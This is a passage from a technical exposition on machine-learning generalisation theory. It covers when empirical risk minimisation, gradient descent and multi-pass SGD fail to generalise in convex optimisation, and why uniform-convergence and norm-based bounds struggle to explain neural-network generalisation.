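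The questionnaire needs about 2^n questions for the counterexample to work with n examples, which is more than 10^30 questions for 100 examples. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduced the requirement to 6n dimensions by hiding directions instead of coordinates.

In d dimensions, there is room for at least 2^(d/6) directions that are all at least 60° apart. Each of Feldman's examples selects a random half of them, V, and its loss is

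ℓ(w, V) = the larger of ½ and the largest value of u·w over the directions u in V.

The unit vector w in one of these directions has a loss of 1 when the example V contains that direction and ½ when it doesn't, because w has an inner product of at most ½ with the unit vector in every other direction. The probability that a given direction appears in none of n examples is 2^(−n). With d = 6n there are at least 2^n directions, so with probability above ½ at least one of them appears in none of the examples. The unit vector in that direction has a training loss of ½, the lowest possible, but an expected loss of ¾. An ERM can therefore return this vector after 10 examples in 60 dimensions, or after 781,265 examples in about 4.7 million dimensions.

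Feldman also showed that the failure occurs for smooth losses, with an excess error of at least 1/128, and for losses that a computer can evaluate in time proportional to d. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values doesn't prevent it. If the losses have a bounded range but may be arbitrarily steep, ERM can fail in two dimensions for any number of examples.

Feldman's results did not settle how many examples ERM needs for an excess error of ε. Uniform convergence takes on the order of d/ε² examples, which is enough for every ERM, but Feldman proved only that some ERMs need d/ε + 1/ε². Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this smaller number is enough for every ERM, up to logarithmic factors.

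The proof compares each loss with its tangent at w∗. By convexity the difference is never negative, and if w∗ lies inside the ball, its average over P equals the excess error of w. As with low error rates, a small average of bounded, non-negative quantities is easy to estimate, so detecting a single bad w takes on the order of 1/ε examples instead of 1/ε². A union bound over a fine grid of vectors multiplies 1/ε by d. The tangents are linear, so their sampling error is of order 1/√n in any dimension, which gives the 1/ε² term.

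Leaving out constants and logarithms, the requirements for a million parameters and an excess error of 0.01 are as follows:

| | Order of examples needed | d = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10 billion |
| Every ERM | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
| One-pass SGD or regularised ERM | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The differences depend on convexity. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) proves that all three rows become d/ε² if the losses have bounded slope but need not be convex. In that case, no algorithm needs fewer examples than ERM in the worst case, up to a constant factor.

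### When every accurate minimiser fails

In Feldman's construction, the zero vector is also an ERM, and it generalises perfectly. Feldman asked whether the same failure could occur in so few dimensions with a unique minimiser. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) shows that it can. For every n, it constructs a problem in 6n dimensions with a strongly convex loss, so the minimiser is unique. With probability at least ½, every vector whose empirical risk is within a constant times n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess error above some positive constant.

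The missing direction depends on the training set, so no fixed term in the loss can point towards it. Random linear terms don't work either, because their averages converge uniformly and so can't line up with a direction that depends on the sample.

Burla and Livni therefore split w into two parts. Each of the 2n possible examples adds a linear term that pushes the first part in a different direction, so after minimisation the first part encodes which examples are in the training set. A convex term uses this encoding to pull the second part towards a direction that none of those examples includes. The second part is the input to Feldman's loss, so the minimiser has a low training loss but a high expected loss.

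Real optimisers can reach a tolerance of order n^(−3/2), unlike the differences of 10^(−213) on the questionnaire. For 10,000 examples it is a constant times 10⁻⁶. However, when the slope is at most 1, the proof's lower bound on excess error is below 0.006 even for the exact minimiser, compared with Feldman's ¼. SGD's guarantee of 1/√n falls below 0.006 only after about 28,000 examples, so the theorem doesn't establish that SGD does better on smaller training sets.

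The solution of regularised ERM always generalises, and its empirical risk is within order n^(−1/2) of the minimum, so not every approximate minimiser at that tolerance can fail. It is an open question whether there are problems where all minimisers with a tolerance between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2) fail.

### A large negative optimisation error

Bottou and Bousquet's decomposition still holds for these problems, since it is an identity, but the estimation error can be large and the optimisation error negative. On the questionnaire with the extra term, the exact minimiser has an estimation error of at least 0.49 on almost every training set. An optimiser that starts at the zero vector and stops there has an excess error of at most 0.01. Its optimisation error is therefore at most −0.48.

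In the earlier one-number example, the optimisation error was −0.02, and three more observations were enough to make it positive. Here more data need not help. With infinitely many questions and 10,000 respondents, the estimation error is still at least 0.49, while one pass of SGD reduces the sum of the estimation and optimisation errors to about 0.01.

The tolerance also no longer indicates the size of the optimisation error. Bottou and Bousquet used uniform convergence to argue that the two are comparable, but the zero vector has a tolerance of about 10^(−213) and an expected risk that differs from the exact minimiser's by almost ½. According to Burla and Livni, one-pass SGD need not even be an approximate ERM. For such problems, it makes more sense to bound the sum of estimation and optimisation error directly, as the proof for SGD does.

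### Why the classical bounds still hold

These failures are consistent with the bounds that depend on d/n. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that uniform convergence holds in any fixed, finite dimension, with a gap of order √(d/n) up to logarithms. In Burla and Livni's problem d/n is 6, so that bound exceeds the largest possible excess error. The failure requires more parameters than examples, so with a fixed number of parameters it disappears as the data grow. If 20 people instead of ten answer the 5,000-question questionnaire, the expected number of questions that everyone skips falls from 4.9 to 0.005.

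The examples also do not rule out uniform convergence for the linear classifiers of the Reuters task, even if these have more weights than training stories. Their loss depends on w only through the single score w·x, so the Rademacher bound BR/√n guarantees uniform convergence in any dimension. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why convex prediction problems usually have this form. For typical losses to be convex in w whether the label is positive or negative, the score must be both convex and concave in w, which makes it linear. The questionnaire loss, by contrast, depends on thousands of entries of w separately.

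These are also worst-case instances, built to make ERM fail, so they are not evidence that minimising the training loss fails on ordinary data. Burla and Livni argue that they are worth studying because SGD and regularised ERM succeed on every convex problem of this kind. Their theorem gives a problem where SGD succeeds but every sufficiently accurate minimiser of the training loss is likely to fail. This rules out one possible explanation for the success of these methods, that convexity itself makes typical minimisers generalise, so that almost any optimiser would work.

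## How step size and number of passes affect generalisation

Since one pass of SGD can succeed where accurate minimisers of the training loss fail, a theory of generalisation has to account for how the optimiser reaches its solution, which depends on the step size η and the number of steps K. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) compared two runs of SGD that make the same random choices on training sets that differ in one example. If the weights of the two runs stay close, training is uniformly stable, so the average generalisation gap is small.

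The setting is again stochastic convex optimisation, with slope at most L and weights of length at most R, and training starts at zero.

### Smooth losses

A loss is smooth if it has no kinks and its curvature never exceeds some constant M. The log loss of a linear classifier is smooth, but the hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1.

Suppose both runs take a step on the same example. For a quadratic loss with curvature λ in some direction, the step multiplies the distance between the runs in that direction by 1 − ηλ. If η is at most 2/M, this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the runs can't move apart. The same is true of every smooth convex loss.

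SGD draws the example that differs with probability 1/n. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL. If r_k is the average distance after k steps,

r_{k+1} ≤ r_k + 2ηL/n.

After K steps the average distance is at most 2ηLK/n. The loss has slope at most L, so the average generalisation gap is at most 2L²ηK/n. GD has the same bound because it uses the changed example at every step, but with weight 1/n.

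For the Reuters classifier with the log loss and story vectors of length 1, L is 1 and M is ¼, so the argument applies to any step size up to 8. Ten passes with a step size of 0.001 give an average gap of at most 0.02 in the log loss.

If every loss also has curvature of at least λ in every direction, each step with η ≤ 1/M multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 − ηλ. This shrinking cancels the growth once the distance reaches 2L/(λn), so the gap is at most 2L²/(λn) however long training continues. The same bound holds for the exact minimiser of a regularised loss.

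### Early stopping in place of a penalty

The bound on the gap rises with every step, while the optimisation error falls. For GD on a smooth loss with η at most 1/M, the empirical risk after K steps is at most R²/(2ηK) above its minimum. That minimum is on average no higher than the lowest expected risk, so the average excess error is at most

R²/(2ηK) + 2L²ηK/n.

This is the bound for regularised ERM with λ replaced by 1/(ηK), so stopping early gives the same guarantee as a penalty. The bound is smallest when ηK = R√n/(2L), where it equals 2LR/√n. With 10,000 examples, R = L = 1 and a step size of ½, GD should stop after 100 steps.

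For SGD with averaged weights and the best step size for each K, Hardt and colleagues obtain a bound of

(LR/√n)·√((n + 2K)/K).

This is √3 times the one-pass guarantee when K = n and approaches √2 times that guarantee as K grows. More passes do not worsen the bound if the step size shrinks enough. Ten passes require a step size about eight times smaller than one pass does.

A faster optimiser can't avoid this trade-off. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* proves that, for smooth convex losses, the worst-case sum of stability and optimisation error is at least a constant times 1/√n for every iterative method. For example, Nesterov's accelerated GD reduces the optimisation error as 1/K² instead of 1/K, so its stability must worsen at least as fast as K²/n, compared with K/n for GD. On quadratic losses with 10,000 examples, Nesterov's method reaches the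 best balance after about 10 steps instead of 100, ignoring constants, but its error at that point is of the same order as GD's.

### Losses with kinks

A kink in the loss can drive two runs apart even when both use the same example. With the loss |w| and a step size of 0.1, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.099 and 0.099 in one step, almost a hundred times as far apart.

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how fast this effect accumulates. For GD, let r_k be the distance between the two runs after k steps. Expanding the square of the next distance gives

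r_{k+1}² ≤ r_k² + 4η²L² + (4ηL/n)·r_k.

The term 4η²L² is there because two gradients can differ by as much as 2L across a kink. The last term comes from the changed example, which alters the gradient of the empirical risk at any point by at most 2L/n. There is no larger term because gradient steps on the same convex function never push two points apart to first order in η.

Over K steps, the kink terms add up to 4η²L²K in the squared distance, or 2ηL√K in the distance itself. The changed example adds at most 4ηLK/n. Bassily and colleagues therefore bound the average gap by

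4L²·(η√K + ηK/n).

The lower bound on the distance shows that the term η√K is unavoidable. Suppose every example but one has the loss max(0, w₁, …, w_d), and the other has a loss that pulls all the weights up very slightly. Without that example, GD starts at a minimum and never moves. With it, the first step makes every weight slightly positive. The gradient of the maximum involves only one of the largest weights, so the second step lowers w₁ by about η, the third lowers w₂, and so on. After K steps the two runs are about η√K apart, provided there are at least K weights.

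### The cost of making gradient descent stable

Adding the optimisation error to the gap and ignoring constants gives a bound on the excess error of GD:

η√K + ηK/n + η + 1/(ηK).

With the common settings K = n and η = 1/√n, the first term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. For the bound to be of order 1/√n, we need η√K ≤ 1/√n and ηK ≥ √n. Dividing the second condition by the first gives √K ≥ n, so GD needs at least n² steps. With K = n², the step size is η = n^(−3/2), which makes ηK/n equal to 1/√n as well.

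For 10,000 examples and L = R = 1, the settings compare as follows, again up to constants:

| Method | Step size | Steps | Gradients computed | Guaranteed excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | 0.01 | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 0.01 |
| GD, smooth losses only | constant | 10² | 10⁶ | 0.01 |
| SGD with n passes | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 0.01 |
| GD, stable settings | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ | 10¹² | 0.01 |
| GD, common settings | 0.01 | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | none |

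At a million gradient evaluations per second, one-pass SGD would finish in a hundredth of a second, but stable GD would take more than eleven days. In the 2007 ranking, SGD's advantage came mainly from needing less computation per step. Here GD also needs 10,000 times as many steps as SGD.

### Problems on which gradient descent overfits

Neither a vacuous upper bound nor instability proves that GD fails to generalise. In the example with the maximum, every minimiser generalises. The one-pass guarantee applies to SGD there, even though SGD is also unstable.

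Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, built a problem on which GD does overfit. They combined the maximum with a loss like that of the questionnaire, where each example covers a random half of the coordinates. With enough coordinates, many remain that no training example covers, and the kinks lead GD along these one at a time. The training loss hardly registers the movement, but a new example covers about half of these coordinates. The excess error is at least a constant times

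η√K + 1/(ηK),

up to a fixed maximum. This sum is smallest at η = K^(−3/4), where it equals 2K^(−1/4). GD therefore needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps for an excess error of ε, whatever its step size, while SGD needs 1/ε².

A penalty doesn't change this. The exact minimiser of the penalised loss generalises, but GD takes too long to get close to it, so the excess error comes from stopping too early. With the usual shrinking steps, the lower bound after K steps is of order λ + 1/(λ√K). For λ = 0.01, reducing the second term to 0.01 takes 10⁸ steps.

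The construction needs at least K·2^(n+5) weights, so it did not settle whether GD can overfit with a realistic number of them. In *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024) proved the same lower bound with on the order of nK + n² weights, or n² when K = n. Their losses are differentiable, whereas the earlier proof relied on an unfavourable choice of slope at the kinks. Their theorem applies only to runs of more than 3,200² steps, about ten million.

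Livni (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced the number of weights further, to order n + K^(1/3). For K up to the order of d³, the excess error is at least a constant times

min(d/n, 1) · min(η√K, 1).

When GD takes K steps of the common size 1/√K, with K at most about n^1.5, its worst-case excess error is of order d/n + 1/√n. This matches, up to logarithmic factors, the bound that Carmon and colleagues proved for every ERM. So in the worst case, GD with these settings does no better than a method that always returns the ERM with the largest excess error.

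However, the constant in Livni's lower bound on the excess error of GD is so small that the bound never exceeds about 0.000007. The slope in the construction is at most 4, so the upper bound for one-pass SGD is 4/√n, which falls below 0.000007 only after about 300 billion examples. The theorem therefore shows how the errors scale, but it doesn't show that GD does noticeably worse than SGD on a data set of ordinary size.

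### Very long runs

These lower bounds leave open whether GD overfits when it trains for a very long time with very small steps. If η shrinks faster than 1/√K, the term η√K goes to zero, and only the term ηK/n in the upper bound suggests that GD eventually overfits. Before 2026, the known examples of such overfitting required a number of steps exponential in n.

Burla and Livni extended their construction, in which the weights encode the training set, to the path of GD. In 6n dimensions and for ηK > √n, they prove that the excess error is at least a constant times

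√(ηK/n^1.5),

up to a fixed maximum, with probability at least ½. The following table compares this with the upper bound for 10,000 examples, leaving out constants and assuming steps so small that η√K doesn't matter.

| ηK | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

The upper and lower bounds agree at ηK = √n, the best stopping point, and at ηK = n^1.5, where GD fails completely. The true worst-case error between these values is unknown. At ηK = n, for example, the upper bound is vacuous but the lower bound goes to zero as n^(−1/4), so GD might be unstable there and still generalise. Livni also lists the question as open for smooth losses, which Burla and Livni's result doesn't cover.

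### What a second pass can do

The one-pass guarantee for SGD does not cover later passes. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied SGD that continues with the step size that is best for one pass. In the worst case, its excess error rises from order 1/√n to a constant by the end of the second pass.

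More generally, they show that the worst-case excess error after K steps is of order η√K + 1/(ηK) from the end of the second pass up to n passes. The lower bound holds with probability ½ on a problem with about 500n weights. Reshuffling the examples between passes doesn't help. If SGD instead draws examples at random with replacement, the same bounds apply after about n·ln n steps.

During the first pass, the weights can encode only the examples SGD has already used, but by the end of the pass they can encode the whole training set. The loss in this construction has a term whose slope depends on the encoded examples. On the second pass, this term moves the weights towards a direction that has a low loss on every training example and a high loss on new ones. GD can do this from its second step because its first step uses every example.

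Smaller steps limit the damage, but they also slow optimisation. For two passes over 10,000 examples, the best constant step size is about 0.0006, which gives a worst-case error of order 0.08. A single pass with a step size of 0.01 guarantees an error of 0.01. The guarantee returns to the one-pass level only after about n passes, with η = n^(−3/2).

Smooth losses have much better generalisation guarantees. With 10,000 examples, a step size of 0.01 and L = 1, the bound on the gap increases by 0.02 with each pass, or by 0.01 if SGD averages its weights. The bound would become vacuous after on the order of √n passes, rather than two. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open the exact worst-case error for smooth losses.

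### Learning without fitting the training set

Bounds on the generalisation gap can fail to explain SGD's behaviour even during its first pass. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs a problem on which SGD learns well but has a high training loss.

In this problem, each example marks a small random set of coordinates. Its loss is the length of the marked part of w, plus a term that steers SGD. If there are enough coordinates, some will by chance have been marked by every example so far. At each step, the steering term makes SGD change the weight of one such coordinate by η. Later examples almost never mark that coordinate, so they don't correct the change.

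At the end of the pass, w has about n entries of size η. The example from step i marks the roughly n − i coordinates that SGD changed after that step, so its loss is about η√(n − i). With η = 1/√n, the average training loss is about 2/3. A new example marks almost none of the changed coordinates, so its loss is close to zero. The zero vector has a loss near zero on both training and new examples, so SGD has an excess error of order 1/√n even though its training loss is about 2/3 above the minimum.

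The tolerance ρ is therefore large while the sum of estimation and optimisation error is small. A proof that adds the training loss to a bound on the gap fails here, because both are constants. Koren and colleagues conclude that neither uniform convergence nor any form of stability explains why one-pass SGD generalises. The classical proof avoids the problem by bounding the expected risk directly.

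Their construction requires a number of weights exponential in n. Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to order n², and Vansover-Hager and colleagues reduced it to order n, both up to logarithmic factors. The effect also depends on using each example exactly once. If SGD draws n examples with replacement, Koren and colleagues prove that, with suitable averaging of the weights, its excess error and generalisation gap are both of order 1/√n.

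### Why repeated passes usually help

Practitioners routinely make many passes over their data, and even language models benefit from a few passes when text is scarce. This is consistent with the lower bounds, because each is proved by first fixing the sample size, step size and number of steps, and then constructing a distribution and a loss on which those settings fail.

The constructions also need at least roughly as many weights as examples, and a loss that can encode the training set in the weights. For linear classifiers with weights of bounded length, uniform convergence rules out this kind of overfitting. GD with K = n and η = 1/√n has an excess error of order 1/√n for these classifiers, even with the hinge loss. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether SGD with several passes can fail similarly when uniform convergence holds.

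On some ordinary problems, more passes provably improve the result. Yan and colleagues show that in linear regression with noise variance σ² and condition number κ, one-pass SGD has an excess error of at least a constant times κσ²d/n for every step-size schedule in the class they study. With repeated passes, SGD can reach the best possible rate, σ²d/(2n), which does not depend on κ. One pass can therefore be far from optimal when κ is large, although averaging the weights can also remove this dependence.

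*On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) bounds the excess error of SGD when each gradient is multiplied by a fixed matrix. Under stronger assumptions than convexity and bounded slope, and with steps that eventually shrink as 1/k, the bound is a sum of terms proportional to 1/K, 1/√(nK) and 1/n. If the three constants were equal, unlimited passes would reduce the bound to a third of its one-pass value.

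Neural networks need a different argument, because their losses aren't convex. A step on the same example can then multiply the distance between two runs by up to 1 + ηM, so with a constant step size the bound grows exponentially. Hardt and colleagues control this growth by shrinking the step size as c/k, and obtain a gap of order K^(1 − 1/(Mc+1))/n, or √K/n when Mc = 1. Their proof also relies on SGD typically taking many steps before it first draws the changed example, by which time the steps are small. GD uses that example from the start, and they could not prove any reasonable form of stability for GD when the loss isn't convex.

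They tested these ideas on image classifiers and a small language model by training two copies of each on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the copies' parameters grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error. On the larger ImageNet, step size affected the gap considerably more than model size did.

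Step sizes that shrink as 1/k are smaller than those used in most practical training. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such small steps can slow optimisation, and proves a stability bound for networks in which scaling all the weights by a constant scales the output by a power of that constant. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, say that the effects of repeated passes are still largely not understood. They calculate the exact course of training for one non-convex model, in the limit where the number of examples and the dimension grow in proportion. In general, SGD with repeated passes follows a different path from GD on the same data and may end in local minima with different statistical properties.

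## Uniform bounds applied to neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes on the result. In a ReLU network, the hidden units, those between input and output, pass on zero whenever the result is negative. Such networks often have more parameters than training examples, in which case the classical uniform bounds are usually vacuous.

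### A VC bound for a small network

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with one layer of 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories of animals and vehicles. The network takes each image as 2,352 numbers. A version with a single output, which could separate animals from vehicles, has 1,205,249 parameters.

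Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the VC dimension h of a ReLU network with L layers satisfies

h ≤ L + S·log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)).

S is the sum, over all layers, of the number of parameters up to and including each layer. R is the sum, over all layers, of the number of units in each layer times the layer's position. Here L = 2, S = 2,409,985 and R = 514, so h is at most about 38 million.

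With 50,000 images, n is far below this value, so the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows all 2^n labellings. The VC bound then adds √(2·ln 2) ≈ 1.18 to the training error, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The added term falls below 1 only at about 206 million images and reaches 0.05 at about 300 billion.

The true VC dimension of this network may be lower. But no formula that uses only the number of parameters d and the number of layers L can give a much smaller upper bound, because Bartlett and colleagues also construct networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times dL·log(d/L). These networks store the labels in the binary digits of their weights, much as the sine classifier does, and use the later layers to extract the digits.

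### Training on random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested how much such networks can memorise. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks on the relabelled data, without changing the step sizes or other settings. The table shows the results without explicit regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are image classifiers, used here in small versions.

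| Network | Parameters | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

All four networks had zero training error on the true labels, and they took only slightly longer to fit the random labels. They also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

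Fitting random labels rules out several explanations for the good results on true labels. If the one-layer network fits random two-way labels as well as it fits random ten-way ones, with an error of 0.7%, its Rademacher complexity is at least 1 − 2 × 0.007 = 0.986, and the bound is vacuous. The complexity does not depend on the true labels, so it is the same whether the network has learned to recognise ships or has memorised noise.

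Uniform stability fails for a similar reason. The constant β must hold for every data set, including those with random labels, where the gap between training and test error rates is about 0.9. A bound that large cannot explain a gap of 0.14 on the true labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against the idea that SGD can reach only a small, simple part of the class. If the reachable part were simple, the training error on random labels would have to be close to the test error, which is high.

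Explicit regularisation doesn't account for most of Inception's success either. Weight decay and random cropping of the images both help, but without them the test error rose only from 11.0% to 14.3%.

The experiment does not rule out that training leads to simple networks when the labels have a pattern and to complicated ones when they don't. If so, a bound that depends on the complexity of the trained network could be small in the first case and large in the second.

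### Implicit bias and norm-based bounds

Gradient descent on a linear predictor does have such a preference. Suppose there are more weights than examples, so that many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and training minimises the squared loss from a start at zero. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ, so the final weight vector w is one as well. If v is another exact fit, then v − w has a product of zero with every input and is therefore perpendicular to w. Pythagoras' theorem gives

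‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖².

Gradient descent thus finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly, although the loss has no penalty on length. For the single example x = (1, 2) with y = 5, it reaches w = (1, 2) rather than, for instance, (5, 0), which also fits exactly. A preference that comes from the training method instead of a penalty is called an implicit bias.

For linear classes, the Rademacher bound depends on the length of the weights and not on their number. After 2016, several groups derived bounds of this kind for networks, hoping that SGD keeps the relevant norms small on real data. A typical one adds to the training error a term proportional to

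(R/(γ√n)) · (product of the layers' spectral norms) · (distance from initialisation),

with further factors for depth and width. Here R is the largest length of an input and γ is the margin. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. The distance measures how far training has moved the weights from their random starting values.

### Double descent

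In Bottou and Bousquet's table, the estimation error rises as the model class grows. Implicit bias can reverse this, as in linear regression on n = 200 examples with independent standard Gaussian features and labels that are pure noise with variance σ². Predicting zero is then best for any number of features d, so the approximation error is always zero. When d is less than n, least squares has an average estimation error of σ²d/(n − d − 1). When d is greater than n, the exact fit with the smallest weight norm has an average estimation error of σ²n/(d − n − 1), which falls as d grows.

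| Features | Estimation error, in units of σ² |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 |
| 190 | 21 |
| 210 | 22 |
| 400 | 1.01 |
| 2,000 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 |

With about 200 features, there is hardly any choice among exact fits, and fitting the noise takes very large weights. More features allow exact fits with smaller weights, which add less error on new examples. If the features also carry a signal, the error usually falls as the model captures it, rises towards d = n, and then falls again, hence the name double descent. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, place the peak at d = n in simulations with 200 examples and a real signal.

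Adding features can do harm. If the signal is spread over many equally strong features, the minimum-norm exact fit recovers on average only a fraction n/d of each true weight. Still, the example shows that the trained predictor's estimation error need not grow with the size of the model.

### Bounds that grow with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked whether norm-based bounds shrink, as they should, when the training set grows. They trained networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using SGD with one example per step. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the examples with a margin of at least 10.

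The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the training set thus cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60%. The bounds grew because the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as n^0.4 and the product of spectral norms grew roughly as n, which more than cancelled the factor 1/√n. A VC bound shrinks with more data, even if it starts too large to be useful.

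Measuring the distance from a better reference point would not help, because networks that started from the same weights but trained on two independent samples also ended further apart as n grew.

The effect depends on the batch size. With batches of 32 examples, the bounds did shrink as the sample size n grew, but more slowly than the test error, at n^(−0.23) compared with n^(−0.44). At a fixed sample size, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds about a hundredfold.

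Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found similar problems with the path norm, which combines the products of weights along all paths from input to output. They trained ResNet-50, a large image classifier, on pictures of clothing. With one optimiser, the path norm fell steadily from about 10⁵ as the training set grew. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, it was below 1 for small training sets and rose and fell irregularly. Reducing Adam's step size tenfold raised it to between 10⁵ and 10⁶. The test error hardly changed, so the path norm doesn't determine how well these networks generalise.

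### The smallest class that could work

A better norm might still give a better bound. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore asked what the best possible choice of class could achieve. A bound with confidence 1 − δ may ignore some unusual training sets. Let A be any collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let F_A contain only the classifiers that the algorithm returns when trained on the sets in A. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform bound is the largest value of

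|E(f) − E_S(f)| over all f in F_A and all S in A,

with A chosen to make this value as small as possible. Here E_S(f) is the average loss of f on the training set S. Leaving out any more classifiers would mean leaving out some that training actually returns. The choice of A and F_A may even use complete knowledge of the data distribution.

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has p independent Gaussian entries, each with variance 32/p, so its squared length is close to 32. The weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step per example, with step size 1, to increase y times the score. The resulting weights are 2n·u for the signal part and, for the noise part, the sum over all examples of y_i times the noise of example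 i.

Suppose that n = 10,000 and p = 10,000,000. The margins are then as follows.

| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Margin (label × score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training set | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise part of the weights contains each training example's own noise, which raises that example's score. The noise of a new example is almost perpendicular to this part of the weights, so the signal determines the prediction, and the classifier gets only about one new example in 26,000 wrong. But if we multiply the noise of every training example by −1 and keep the signal and the label, the classifier gets all 10,000 of the altered examples wrong.

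This altered training set, S′, is exactly as likely as S because Gaussian noise is symmetric, and the argument against uniform convergence depends on this. For δ = 0.05 and any permitted collection A, the probability that S is outside A is at most 5%, and the same bound holds for S′. With enough noise entries, there is also at most a 5% probability that the classifier trained on S has a test error above some small ε, and at most a 5% probability that it gets any example in S′ right. These four probabilities add up to at most 20%, so at least 80% of training sets avoid all four events.

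For any one of them, the trained classifier f belongs to F_A and S′ belongs to A. The expected error of f is at most ε, but its error on S′ is 100%. The tightest uniform bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, even though we can choose A so that every classifier in F_A has test error below ε.

The Rademacher bound for linear classes still holds here, but it is useless. The weights have length about 6√n and an input has length about 5.7, so even with the full training margin of 36, the bound adds about 1.9 to the training error, however large n is.

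### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained a ReLU network in the usual way to classify points by which of two spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 1,000 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.1. The network had one layer of 100,000 hidden units, and they trained it on between about 4,000 and 65,000 examples, in batches of 64.

The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. For the altered training set, they moved every point straight to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The points are spread evenly over both spheres, so the altered set is as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in the altered set, even with 60,000 points. The argument for the linear example therefore applies here too, but it relies on a measurement instead of a calculation.

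The argument needs a whole set of errors that corresponds to the training set and has the same distribution. Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause an error, would not have been enough. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that an earlier study of the same spheres had found errors close to random test points by moving those points in arbitrary directions.

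Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the effect to the architecture. They analysed infinitely wide ReLU networks in which the only added constant is at the output. If such a network is trained to output +1 on the inner sphere and −1 on the outer one, its output at a training point x and at the matching point x′ on the other sphere satisfy

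f(x′) = c·f(x) + (1 − c)·b,

where c is the ratio of the new radius to the old. The number b depends on the training set and on the initial scale of the output constant. For a point on the inner sphere, f(x) = 1 and c = 1.1, so f(x′) = 1.1 − 0.1·b, which has the correct negative sign only if b is above 11. For a point on the outer sphere, b has to be above 10.

Without an output constant, b is zero and the network mislabels every moved training point. But it then can't use the distance from the centre, so it also mislabels half of all new points. With a large enough constant, the altered set is no longer a problem. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of this data set and an architecture that favours direction over distance, and they doubt that it matters for more realistic data.

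### What the 2019 result covers

The proof concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be from the expected error in either direction. In the linear example, the classifiers' error on some possible training sets is far above their expected error. This is harmless, because a guarantee only requires that the expected error not be much above the training error. A one-sided bound could therefore be small, since every classifier in F_A may have a low expected error, but relying on that low error would assume what the bound is supposed to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques bound both sides and are not easy to make one-sided. They also show that PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to randomised predictors, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

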